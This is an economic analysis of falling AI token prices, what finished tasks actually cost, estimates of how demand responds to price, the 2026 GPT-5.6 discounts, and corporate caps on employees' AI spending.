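Smaller and sparser models account for some of the largest savings. A mixture-of-experts model divides its network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Du gives the example of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion of them per token, which reduces the computing per token about eighteenfold. Developers have also learned to train small models to do what previously only large ones could, so a firm can get last year's ability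 from a model that costs far less to run.

Du calculates that chips contributed almost nothing to the decline in prices and that software and model design explain practically all of it. This claim is too strong, because Du's figure for software and design is whatever remains after subtracting the measured contribution of hardware. That remainder also includes any reduction in profit margins, so it cannot separate better engineering from price competition.

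There is good evidence of a price war. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price and DeepSeek entered with a model at $0.14 per million input tokens. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Both models work through problems at length before answering. Du concludes that the high price of such models had reflected market power more than cost, although DeepSeek's model may also have been cheaper to run.

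The July 2026 cut to Luna's price probably had both causes. OpenAI credits years of efficiency gains in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). It says its own model rewrote low-level code, which cut serving costs by 20%, and improved the way it generates tokens, which raised efficiency by more than 15%. Even if the two gains add up fully, they reduce cost by about 30%, far less than the 80% price cut. The rest must come from earlier savings that OpenAI had not passed on or from a thinner margin. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models on the same day, and Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than its predecessor.

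### What a finished task costs

A 2,000-token answer at $10 per million tokens costs 2 cents. An agent that uses 2 million tokens at $1 per million costs $2, which is 100 times as much even though each token is a tenth of the price.

Because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step, its token use grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of a job, the agent has read 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens after n steps. A 100-step job takes about 5 million input tokens, although the final record is only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

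At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, caching cuts the cost of reading 5.05 million input tokens by 93%, from $10.10 to about 75 cents. The 4.95 million reread tokens cost about 50 cents, and the 100,000 new ones cost 25 cents, including the 25% surcharge that OpenAI adds for storing them. The discount depends on the programmer keeping the beginning of each request unchanged, so some of the saving comes from know-how.

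One coding session with Fable 5 that Willison recorded in June used 55.9 million tokens and cost $74.06, or $1.32 per million, although the model's list price per million was $10 for input and $50 for output. Cached input, priced at $1 per million, made up 98% of his tokens that day but only about 69% of his roughly $83 bill, because output tokens cost 50 times as much. When Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% in September, Woolf estimated that coding agents would cost 70–75% less to run. With Willison's mix of tokens, the cut would have reduced the bill by about half.

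OpenRouter's averages suggest the same gap between the price of a token and the total bill. In October, agents averaged 86,200 tokens per request and 112 turns per conversation, while software that behaved like a person typing averaged about 3,500 tokens and six turns. In early November, the average price per million tokens was $0.12 for agents and $0.41 for the other software. Multiplying these averages gives a rough cost per conversation of $1.16 for agents and less than a cent for the other software.

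Reasoning tokens add to the bill less visibly. Many models now write out intermediate working before they answer, and suppliers charge for it as output even if the customer never reads it. Customers can usually choose how much of this work the model does. In Willison's informal test, each model draws a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 12 cents at high effort and 89 cents at maximum effort. The previous Astra cost 25% more per token, and its drawings cost 18 cents and 63 cents at the same settings. One drawing proves little about either model, but it shows that a bill can rise even when the price per token falls.

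Larger tests confirm that list prices are a poor guide to what a model costs to use. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, publishes what it pays to run its whole set of tests on each one. In Willison's comparison of these costs as of October, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 all scored 53 on the company's index of ability, but the tests cost $2,407 with Argon, $5,324 with Astra and $13,129 with Fable. Fable cost more than twice as much as Astra, although their list prices for input and output were the same and Fable's cached input was cheaper. Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and cost $8,708, which is 64% more than Astra, although its list price was 60% lower.

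Artificial Analysis's November results for Meta's Muse Ember show the same thing among cheap models. For ordinary prompts, Ember, GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 all cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

| Model and effort setting | Cost per task | Score on the ability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | $0.04 | about 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna, extra high | $0.10 | about 23.5 |
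| Muse Ember, extra high | $0.12 | about 34 |
| Muse Ember, maximum | $0.14 | about 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extra high | $0.25 | about 34.5 |

Ember matched Haiku at about half the cost. Part of the difference may come from long prompts, because Anthropic charges five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and part from Ember's cheaper cached input. Haiku's own cost per task rose to about six times as much when its effort setting went from low to extra high.

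Three measures of the price increase at GPT-5.5's launch in April 2026 range from 20% to 100%. OpenAI doubled the list price from GPT-5.4's $2.50 and $15 per million tokens to $5 and $30. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) used OpenRouter's billing records to follow customers who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Their average cost per million tokens rose by 49% to 92%, depending on prompt length, because GPT-5.5 gave shorter answers to long prompts. Artificial Analysis found an increase of only 20% on its tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor*.

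Summerville's comparison uses real work, but it measures the cost of tokens rather than of finished tasks, so it would miss any saving from the new model needing fewer requests. It also covers only a few days on either side of the launch, when early switchers may have been trying the new model on different work. Artificial Analysis holds the tasks fixed, which is closer to what a firm wants to know, although test questions are tidier than a firm's own work. The increase in cost per finished task was probably well below 100%, but for a given firm it could have been almost any figure up to 100%.

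### Retries, review and other charges

A task is finished when somebody accepts the result. If each attempt costs c in tokens and r in review, and succeeds with probability q, a firm that keeps trying until it succeeds pays an average of (c + r)/q per finished task.

The cost of checking results can make an expensive model the cheaper choice. Suppose one model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while another costs $1.50 and succeeds 85% of the time. If a program can check the results for free, the cheap model costs $0.83 per finished task and the expensive one $1.76. If a clerk has to spend about ten minutes checking each result, at a cost of $5, the cheap model costs $9.17 and the expensive one $7.65. Even if the cheap model's tokens were free, it would cost $8.33 per finished task with the clerk, so the firm should still buy the expensive model. This may be one reason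 frontier models receive most of the spending on Ramp even though cheaper models are available.

Suppliers also charge for things other than tokens. Google Cloud gives customers 5,000 free web searches a month and then charges $14 per 1,000. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 searches adds 70 cents to the bill, almost as much as the input for the 100-step job above. Google also charges 10% more for tokens if the customer opts out of its worldwide pool of computers, which a firm might do if it has rules about where its data may go.

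Before general-purpose models, these other costs often determined whether automation was worthwhile. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost to American businesses of automating visual tasks with computer vision, and found it worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for such tasks. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A perfect system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. The price of running the model hardly mattered, because the bakery had too little work to spread the development cost across.

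A bakery could now avoid most of that development cost by sending a photograph to a general-purpose model for a fraction of a cent. It would still need a camera in the right place, somebody to test whether the model can spot spoiled flour, and a baker to act on the answer.

### Which price a firm faces

A firm deciding whether to deploy a model has to consider the cost per finished task, and tokens' share of that cost varies widely between firms. For a software company that runs agents all day and tests their code automatically, tokens are most of the cost, so the 2026 price cuts reduced it substantially. For the wholesaler, whose clerks read every draft, a thousandfold fall in the price of GPT-4-level ability saves only a few dollars a day.

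How a firm buys AI also determines whether it benefits from a price cut. API customers pay the new price immediately. When OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, it left subscription prices unchanged but made Luna count for less against each subscriber's usage limit, which helps only employees who would otherwise reach that limit. Firms that use AI built into an accounting package benefit only if the package's maker lowers its price or adds features.

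The median paying firm on Ramp seems to buy little more than chat seats, so its bill has probably fallen little or not at all. If such firms did not use AI more after the cuts of 2026, that would be only weak evidence that price doesn't matter to them, because the price they pay hardly changed. Their use before the cuts is better evidence, because extra questions within a subscription's limit were already free. Firms that use AI lightly left most of that free use untouched, if their staff resemble the executives who average 1.5 hours a week. Subscription limits do constrain long agent jobs, and the price of a token can still determine which of those a firm attempts.

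## How much use responds to price

API customers pay a new token price as soon as the supplier changes it, so their purchases are the best evidence on how use responds to price. If a 1% price cut leads customers to use 0.5% more tokens, the price elasticity is −0.5. Elasticities are normally negative because people buy less when prices rise. Economists ignore the sign when comparing them, so −2 counts as larger than −0.5.

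A price cut raises total spending only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than 1 in absolute value. Spending is price times quantity, so for small changes its percentage change is roughly the sum of the percentage changes in price and quantity. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 1% price cut increases use by about 0.5%, so spending falls by about 0.5%. With an elasticity of −2, the same cut increases use by about 2%, so spending rises by about 1%.

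Large price cuts need a compound version of the same rule. If the elasticity is the same at every price and the price falls to a fraction r of its old level, use is multiplied by r^(−e) and spending by r^(1−e), where e is the elasticity without its minus sign. With an elasticity of −0.5, halving the price raises use by 41% and cuts spending by 29%. With an elasticity of −2, it quadruples use and doubles spending.

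Economists call it the Jevons effect when a fall in price raises total spending or resource use. The name comes from William Stanley Jevons, an economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency design, proves the spending rule above, then assumes that demand for inference has an elasticity above one because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. The assumption is plausible, but the paper does not estimate the elasticity.

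Spending and computing use do not always move together. If a supplier halves its price because each token now needs half as much computing, total computing rises only if customers more than double their use. If the supplier instead accepts a thinner margin, computing per token stays the same and any extra use raises the total. Suppliers probably cut prices in 2026 for both reasons, so growth in computing does not prove that elasticity is above one.

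### One seller, one model and the whole market

When one product gets cheaper, some customers use more AI and others switch to that product. Suppose ten companies host the same open-weight model, and one of them, which sells 100 million tokens a day, cuts its price by 10%. Its sales rise by 30 million tokens a day, or 30%, so its elasticity is about −3. Of the 30 million, 18 million come from the other hosts, 8 million from customers who had been using other models, and 4 million are tokens that nobody would have bought at the old price.

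If all ten hosts cut their prices by 10%, they no longer take customers from each other. Each gains about 12 million tokens, so the elasticity of demand for the model is about −1.2. If every supplier of every model cuts its price by 10%, each host gains only the 4 million tokens of new use, and the elasticity of demand for the whole market is about −0.4.

Only the market elasticity shows whether cheaper AI leads firms to use more of it. A single seller's elasticity is larger than the market's as long as products compete, because it includes customers won from rivals. Products that firms use together are an exception. OpenAI suggests that a programmer could plan a job with Sol, the strongest of its GPT-5.6 models, and have the cheaper Luna carry it out. A price cut for Luna would then raise the use of both.

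Elasticity also depends on how long customers have to respond. A software company can let its agents run longer on the day the price falls, while a firm that has never used the API may need months to prepare. If the market's elasticity were −0.5 after a month and −1.5 after two years, halving the price would first reduce total spending by 29%, then eventually raise it to 41% above its original level.

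Long-run elasticity is much harder to measure, because so much else changes in two years. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, found that weekly use on OpenRouter tripled between late August 2025 and late February 2026. YipitData estimated that the effective price there fell 44% in the second half of 2025. Together, these figures give an elasticity of about −2, but this calculation attributes to lower prices all the growth that came from better models, new customers and the spread of agents.

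### Estimates from OpenRouter

To isolate the effect of price, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model. Their 32,539 observations, collected from OpenRouter's public pages, each cover one model at one host on one day. They used only open-source models, because the companies that sell a given closed model all charge nearly the same price. Their estimates adjust for each host's speed, its delay before answering and the longest prompt it accepts.

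When Demirer and colleagues compared all models and hosts on the same day, they found an elasticity of −0.55. This probably understates how much use responds to price, since better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. When they adjusted for which model each host was selling, the elasticity was −1.08. A cheap host might still be popular for some other reason, such as reliability, so their strictest comparison also removes lasting differences between hosts and anything that affects a model across all hosts on a given day. It measures whether a host gains tokens when its price falls relative to other hosts of the same model, and gives an elasticity of −1.11.

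The standard error of that estimate is 0.22, so the plausible range is about −0.7 to −1.5, which includes values on both sides of the threshold for a Jevons effect. Customers can also let OpenRouter's software choose the host, partly based on price, so some of the measured response may be automatic rerouting rather than customers' decisions.

Even if −1.11 is right, it is the elasticity for one seller among several that offer the same model, so the market's elasticity must be smaller in magnitude. Demirer and colleagues conclude that falling prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They leave open a Jevons effect over several years, because firms may take time to decide whether to use models and how much.

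Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) repeated these estimates in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, using more detailed data licensed from OpenRouter. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026 and provide about 53,000 observations for this test.

| Comparison | Public data | Licensed data |
|---|---|---|
| All open models and hosts on the same day | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| The same model at different hosts and dates | −1.08 | −1.17 |
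| Changes in a host's price relative to other hosts of the same model | −1.11 | +0.28 |

The first two estimates hold up well, but the strictest one does not. An estimate of +0.28 would mean hosts gained customers when they raised prices, although it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Hosts that charge more when they are busy could produce this result. Posted prices may also be a poor measure of what customers pay. Borri and colleagues found that the price actually paid per token fell by about 30% during 2025, while the average posted price stayed roughly flat. Since the strictest comparison was the main evidence for an elasticity just above one, that elasticity is now doubtful even for a single host.

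Lisk used a different method because the posted price of an individual model rarely changes. Such changes accounted for only 0.02% of the price variation in the data. Lisk sorted each company's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and tracked each group's average price. These averages vary more, but they also fall when customers switch to cheaper models within a group, which is a change in demand rather than in price. To reduce this problem, Lisk used only the price variation predicted by the number and quality of competing products.

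The average elasticity for a group was −0.78. This estimate depends on the assumed size of the market, since OpenRouter's data exclude customers who buy elsewhere. Lisk assumed the whole market was twice as large as OpenRouter. The elasticity is −1.10 if the market was 1.5 times as large, and −1.21 if it was 2.5 times. At three times, the model breaks down and implies that customers buy more when prices rise. Lisk treats the exact figure as suggestive.

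Lisk's model also illustrates how much smaller a market elasticity may be. In its main version, a 1% price cut for every product would raise total use on OpenRouter by only about 0.1%. That figure is the model's price coefficient, 0.211, multiplied by the share of the market outside OpenRouter. Lisk assumed that share was one half in every week, so the figure isn't a measurement of the market's response.

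*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found an even smaller response. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, which would be an elasticity of −0.05 to −0.07, so the study describes demand as inelastic. But the comparison doesn't adjust for quality, and Anthropic's models were heavily used despite their high prices. A customer who pays more for a better model might still use much more of it if its price fell.

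### Why costly tasks are a poor test

Anthropic found in one million API transcripts from August 2025 that businesses used its models more for costlier tasks. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of occupation and for how people worked with the model on each task, the pattern reversed, and a task that cost 1% more was 0.29% less common. Anthropic infers that a 10% lower cost for a task would raise its use by only about 3%. Cost explained just 2.5% of the variation in use that remained after the adjustments.

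Even the adjusted figure compares different tasks, since a task in Anthropic's data costs more mainly because it needs more tokens. It is therefore not a demand curve, which shows how much of the same thing customers would buy at different prices. If costly tasks are still more valuable after the adjustment, the comparison understates the importance of price. It may overstate it if models fail more often on long tasks and firms avoid those tasks for that reason. The adjustments cannot remove either problem completely.

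Anthropic also measured each task's share of transcripts rather than the amount of use. If it halved all its prices and every customer then doubled their use for every task, each task's share would stay the same, and so would the −0.29. Anthropic notes in a footnote that how sensitive its customers are to competitors' prices is a separate question.

Cloud computing may be a better guide, because firms rent computers by the hour much as they rent models by the token. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites one recent study that found average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 in size for different groups of rented machines, and another that found about 0.5. The first study's estimates are for single products, so the elasticity of cloud computing as a whole is probably smaller. The paper also cites evidence that cheaper computing can greatly increase use by encouraging new applications.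 This evidence and the elasticity estimates could both be right if new applications take years to develop.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A temporary discount on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI had released three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July: Sol, the mid-range Terra and the low-cost Luna. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers paid half price for Terra and Luna and full price for Sol. On 30 July, OpenAI cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. With the discount, customers then paid 60% less than the original price for Terra and 90% less for Luna.

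OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discount with the average for 8–26 July. Sol's use rose only 11%. The elasticities and spending changes below are calculated from OpenRouter's figures for Terra and Luna.

| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price from 30 July, as a share of the original | 40% | 10% |
| Growth in daily tokens | 5.6 times | 13.8 times |
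| Implied growth in spending | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Implied elasticity | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| Elasticity after allowing for Sol's growth | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Elasticity using the average price over all 19 days | −2.0 | −1.4 |

The elasticities come from the compound rule. Terra's price fell by a factor of 2.5 while its use grew by a factor of 5.6, so its elasticity is 1.88, because 2.5 to the power of 1.88 is 5.6. Dividing the percentage change in use by the percentage change in price would give about 8 for Terra and 14 for Luna. Those numbers are meaningless for such large changes, because a price can fall by at most 100% while use can grow without limit.

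Customers got only 50% off in the first three days, so the average price was higher than the first row suggests. Correcting for this hardly affects Terra, but it changes Luna's elasticity from −1.1 to −1.4. Spending on Luna rose at least 1.4 times, which would be the increase if customers had bought every token at the lowest price. If they had used the same amount each day, spending would have risen about 2.25 times. The true figure is probably closer to 1.4, because customers had a much stronger reason to use Luna after its list price fell.

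A more serious problem is that the models were only 18 days old when the discount began. Price cuts often come months after a launch, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes, and by then customers have usually settled on how much to use a model. Many of OpenRouter's customers may still have been trying out Terra and Luna, and would have used them more even at full price. But Sol came out on the same day, and its use barely grew until it got its own 50% discount on 17 August, when it jumped immediately. Newness alone therefore can't explain the increases, and lower prices almost certainly caused a large part of them.

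It is less clear how much of the extra use was new. Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while rival companies' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and the share of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that about three quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. Changes in share cannot establish this, because a rival's share falls whenever its use grows more slowly than the total, even if it loses no customers. Most rivals' token volumes rose during the discount, although Anthropic's did not.

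OpenRouter's figures show that OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%. So total use on the platform must have grown by less than about 15%, and rivals' combined use by less than about 8%.

How much of that growth the discount caused depends on how fast OpenRouter would have grown without it. At the pace Lisk recorded over the previous winter, the platform would have grown by about 12% over 19 days. In that case, the discount added very little to total use, and most of the new Terra and Luna tokens replaced tokens from other models. If the platform would otherwise have stopped growing, nearly all of those tokens could have been extra use. OpenRouter had been growing fast for more than a year, so it seems more likely that much of the new use replaced use of other models.

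Some customers may also have moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere. A firm that had been buying Luna directly from OpenAI could halve its bill by sending the same requests through OpenRouter. Its tokens would then count as growth on OpenRouter, even though the firm used no more AI than before.

When the 50% discount ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, though OpenAI's list-price cuts remained. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used either model during the discount, about 32% used them again in the next six days, and about 18% used them at least as much as before. Yet average daily use of the two models was 38% higher than during the discount. The higher price probably didn't cause that increase, so comparing the two periods isn't enough to measure how use responds to price.

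OpenRouter later said the increase was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. Some may have tested the models while they were cheap and put them into full use once the tests were finished. If so, the discount worked partly by giving customers a reason to learn what the models could do. Six days of data are too few to confirm this, but they do show that a handful of customers can raise total use even when most others have stopped.

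### Whose use the estimates measure

The better estimates for individual products mostly lie between −0.8 and −2. In the short run, the whole market's elasticity is probably below one in magnitude, because much of the response to a single product's price is users switching between products. Even with an elasticity of −0.5, halving the price of every model would raise total use by 41%. Kim, Kim and Koning told start-ups about other firms' experience with AI, and those start-ups found 44% more uses for it with no price cut. The comparison suggests that lower prices and better know-how can each have a substantial effect on firms already interested in AI, although the 41% refers to tokens and the 44% to the number of uses.

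A low elasticity is also to be expected when tokens are a small part of the cost of each finished task. Suppose tokens make up 5% of that cost at an insurer, where people review every output, and 80% at a software company that tests its agents' code automatically. If token prices halve, the cost of a task falls by 2.5% at the insurer and 40% at the software company. If use at both firms has an elasticity of −2 with respect to the total cost of a task, it rises by about 5% at the insurer and nearly triples at the software company.

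Heavy users like the software company account for most token use, so the overall price elasticity is close to theirs. For example, if heavy users account for 90% of tokens and have an elasticity of −1.2, while light users account for the rest and have an elasticity of −0.1, the overall elasticity is −1.09.

Firms that start using AI have even less influence on these estimates. Among Ramp's paying customers in October, the top 1% spent about 625 times as much per employee as the median firm. If one of those top firms raised its spending by 10%, it would add about the same amount of spending as 62 firms of its size going from nothing to the median. Demirer and colleagues measured percentage changes in tokens at each host, so they could not tell whether extra tokens came from new or existing customers.

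A better test of whether price keeps non-users out would be to count the firms that start paying for AI in the year or two after a price cut. Ideally, only some of a group of similar firms would get the lower price. The GPT-5.6 discount could have provided a little of this evidence, but OpenRouter did not report how many of the 100,000 customers had never paid for a model before. Even the new customers would have been unusual, because a firm can benefit from cheaper tokens on OpenRouter only if it has someone who can write software that calls a model.

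## Budget caps and the move to cheaper models in 2026

Price is most likely to be the binding constraint at the firms that use AI most, because they have programmers who can run agents, tests that check the output, and large token bills. In the spring of 2026, some of these firms encouraged employees to use as many tokens as they could. By the summer, several had capped what each employee could spend.

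### From leaderboards to caps

In April, Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) described "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible. Several technology companies ranked their employees by token use on internal leaderboards, and monthly AI spending by Ramp's customers had quadrupled in the year to February. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process those tokens, said an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

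Meanwhile, suppliers were changing how they charged large customers. The price of a seat on Anthropic's enterprise plan once included enough use for a typical working day, but Anthropic replaced this with a fee of $20 per seat a month plus API prices for every token (Willison, 2026, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*). Anthropic dates the change to November 2025, but existing customers found out only when they renewed their contracts, which typically run for a year. OpenAI began charging by the token for Codex, its coding agent, on 2 April, and extended the new terms to all existing enterprise plans on 23 April.

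In one month, Willison used tokens that would have cost $2,180 at API prices, but he paid $200 for them through two individual subscriptions. A firm that moved from similar terms to metered billing would pay about eleven times as much for the same work. The increase may be smaller for most firms, because most employees use far fewer tokens than Willison and the old enterprise plans may have been less generous. But the newest models also cost more that April. GPT-5.5 had twice the list price of its predecessor, and Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 after Willison adjusted for the same text using more tokens.

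Under the old plans, even an agent job that would probably fail was worth trying. Now the firm pays for every attempt, but the employee who starts it doesn't, so a spending cap gives the employee a reason to consider the price.

The best-known case is Uber, whose technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, as quoted in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026). An employee with two tools can spend $3,000 a month.

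The overrun is weak evidence about price because Uber set the budget in 2025, when, as Willison points out, nobody could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The $1,500 cap is better evidence, but it affects only people who use agents heavily. The median paying firm on Ramp spent less than $15 per employee in June.

Other large companies also cut back. Meta and AT&T capped employees' AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), and Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards in May. Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences, officially so that its engineers would use Microsoft's own coding agent, though sources told The Verge that the decision was partly financial.

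Companies kept capping employees' AI spending after the summer's price cuts. In October the consulting company Accenture limited employees to $29 per month of Claude use, after some had spent thousands of dollars (Hale, 2026, *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude*). That would pay for less than half of the $74 coding session that Willison recorded in June. But the limit covers only Claude, so Accenture's employees may still be able to do such work with other models. Apple lowered its own cap in November, according to Tilo (2026) in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*.

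These are a handful of famous companies, and it is hard to tell how typical they are. Ramp found from payment records that the biggest spenders' AI costs jumped by 50% or more in about one month in four. Surveys by companies that sell cost-control software are much weaker evidence, because the sellers profit if managers worry about overruns, and managers who already worry are more likely to respond. A large overrun can also reflect a small budget, since a firm that planned to spend almost nothing on AI can overrun by 300% and still spend very little.

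### The August fall in spending

In September Ramp reported that the top 1% of AI spenders had cut their spending by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee a month. It warned that many engineers take holidays in August, that the top 1% is a small and volatile group, and that late transactions, which had already led it to raise July's figure, could change the figures.

The last warning turned out to be the important one.

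| Top 1% of AI spenders, per employee per month | First published | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | about $7,400 | $7,976 |
| August 2026 | $7,205 | $8,568 |
| September 2026 | $9,568 | about $9,400 |
| October 2026 | $10,200 | none yet |

The reported fall from July to August came from comparing a revised July figure with an unrevised August figure, which Ramp later raised by 19%. The first published figures for the two months differ by less than 3%. The later figures show a 7% rise, unless Ramp has since raised July's figure again. The later figure for September follows from Kharazian's statement that October's $10,200 was a 9% increase.

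The heaviest users did not cut their total spending in 2026, or at least not for long, but growth slowed. AI spending by Ramp's customers quadrupled in the year to February, or about 12% growth a month. In October it reached a new peak but grew by only 1.65% that month, a rate that would add about 22% in a year.

Much of the slowdown reflects lower prices. In a sample of Ramp's customers, token use rose 37% in the four weeks to late October, while spending on tokens rose only 9%. Firms that were strictly rationing AI would not have increased their use that quickly, though some might have increased it more without caps.

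### Trading down

The move to cheaper models also limited some customers' spending. Frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell from 53% to 45% in late summer, but was still higher than at the start of July. Mid-range models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet grew. Some businesses told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for all staff because these models performed nearly as well.

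The move to cheaper models doesn't seem to have gone much further in the autumn. Frontier models accounted for 67.7% of token spending in September and 69.5% in October.

Fable 5, the most expensive model, had sold slowly from the start. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in its first month, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. In July businesses spent about three quarters as much on Fable as on Sol. Ramp's sample leans towards technology firms, so ordinary businesses probably used Fable even less.

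Ramp concluded that Fable had revealed an upper limit on what businesses will pay for AI. One month of sales is weak evidence for that, particularly for a model whose release the American government had briefly blocked. A firm that picks Sol over Fable may also be willing to spend a great deal on Sol, and have decided only that the better model isn't worth double the price for its work. Kharazian similarly told Roytburg in September that businesses will pay high prices but compare them with what else is on the market.

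### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. Insiders said customers had not increased their spending, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

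This plateau is separate from a correction in October, when *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) covered a report that the company's revenue was well below what investors had believed. Comparing November's $50 billion with figures from before that correction would wrongly suggest that revenue had collapsed.

Flat revenue would support the cost explanation if it meant customers had reached the limit of what they could pay, but it could have other causes. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, though OpenAI didn't release that model until November, so it can't explain why revenue was flat in October. Another possible cause is that rivals have strong products. In Ramp's sample of token bills, OpenAI's share of spending fell from 44% to 35% between late September and late October, although in Kharazian's monthly figures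 OpenAI's token sales grew slightly faster than Anthropic's.

Annualised revenue is also a flawed measure, because it combines current subscriptions with a projection of metered use and includes consumers as well as firms. OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Because OpenAI had cut its prices, customers who spent the same amount in November as in September were probably using considerably more tokens.

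### Why a few firms matter so much

The top 1% of firms bring in about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to Roytburg and Kharazian. If those firms cut their spending by 10%, the two suppliers would lose 8% of that revenue, and the other firms together would have to spend 40% more to replace it. On Ramp, which has more than 85,000 business customers, the top 1% of those that pay for AI is about 500 firms. Many of them depend on venture capital, so a bad year for investors could make them cut back at the same time, regardless of token prices.

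News about AI revenue is therefore mostly about these firms. Between August and October, while Accenture and others imposed limits, the median paying firm's spending rose from $14.74 to $16.32 per employee a month. A cap of $1,500, or even $29, would not have affected most of that firm's employees.

### Thrift or skill?

On one reading, firms that know how to use AI have more good work for it than they can afford, so price limits how heavily they use it. The best evidence for this is the switch to metered billing, which raised prices for heavy users while their know-how stayed much the same. Within months, several of them had introduced budget caps.

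On another reading, these firms used AI well but hadn't learned which model to buy for each job. Suppose a team runs 100 agent jobs a month. A frontier model can do all of them at $10 a job, while a mid-range model can do 70 of them at $3 a job.

| How the team chooses a model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Frontier model for everything | $1,000 |
| Mid-range model for the 70 easier jobs, frontier model for the rest | $510 |
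| Mid-range model for everything, then the frontier model for the 30 failures | $1,050 |

The last figure includes $15 of an engineer's time to spot and restart each failed job. A team that can tell in advance which jobs the cheaper model will fail halves its bill for the same work, but a team that can't saves nothing by trying the cheaper model first. A company-wide default is weak evidence of skill, since a finance department can impose one without knowing anything about the jobs. It's better evidence if engineers override the default for the jobs the cheaper model would fail.

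Suppliers have had little reason to teach this skill. In May, Kharazian argued that Anthropic's incentives were misaligned with its customers' (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). A company that charges by the token earns more when a customer sends an easy job to an expensive model. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. OpenAI would then bear the cost when a job went to the wrong model, and customers would need the skill less.

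Uber's experience fits the second reading better. In May its chief operating officer said that Claude Code was behind a quarter of the company's code changes, but that he couldn't yet link this to more useful features for customers. A firm in that position doesn't know whether $1,500 a month is too much or too little. *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August Uber's technology chief was saying the tokenmaxxing phase was ending because firms wanted a return on their spending. Later that month, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reported that Uber was spending less on AI while using it more. Price cuts probably account for some of that, but Uber must also have been wasting money in the spring.

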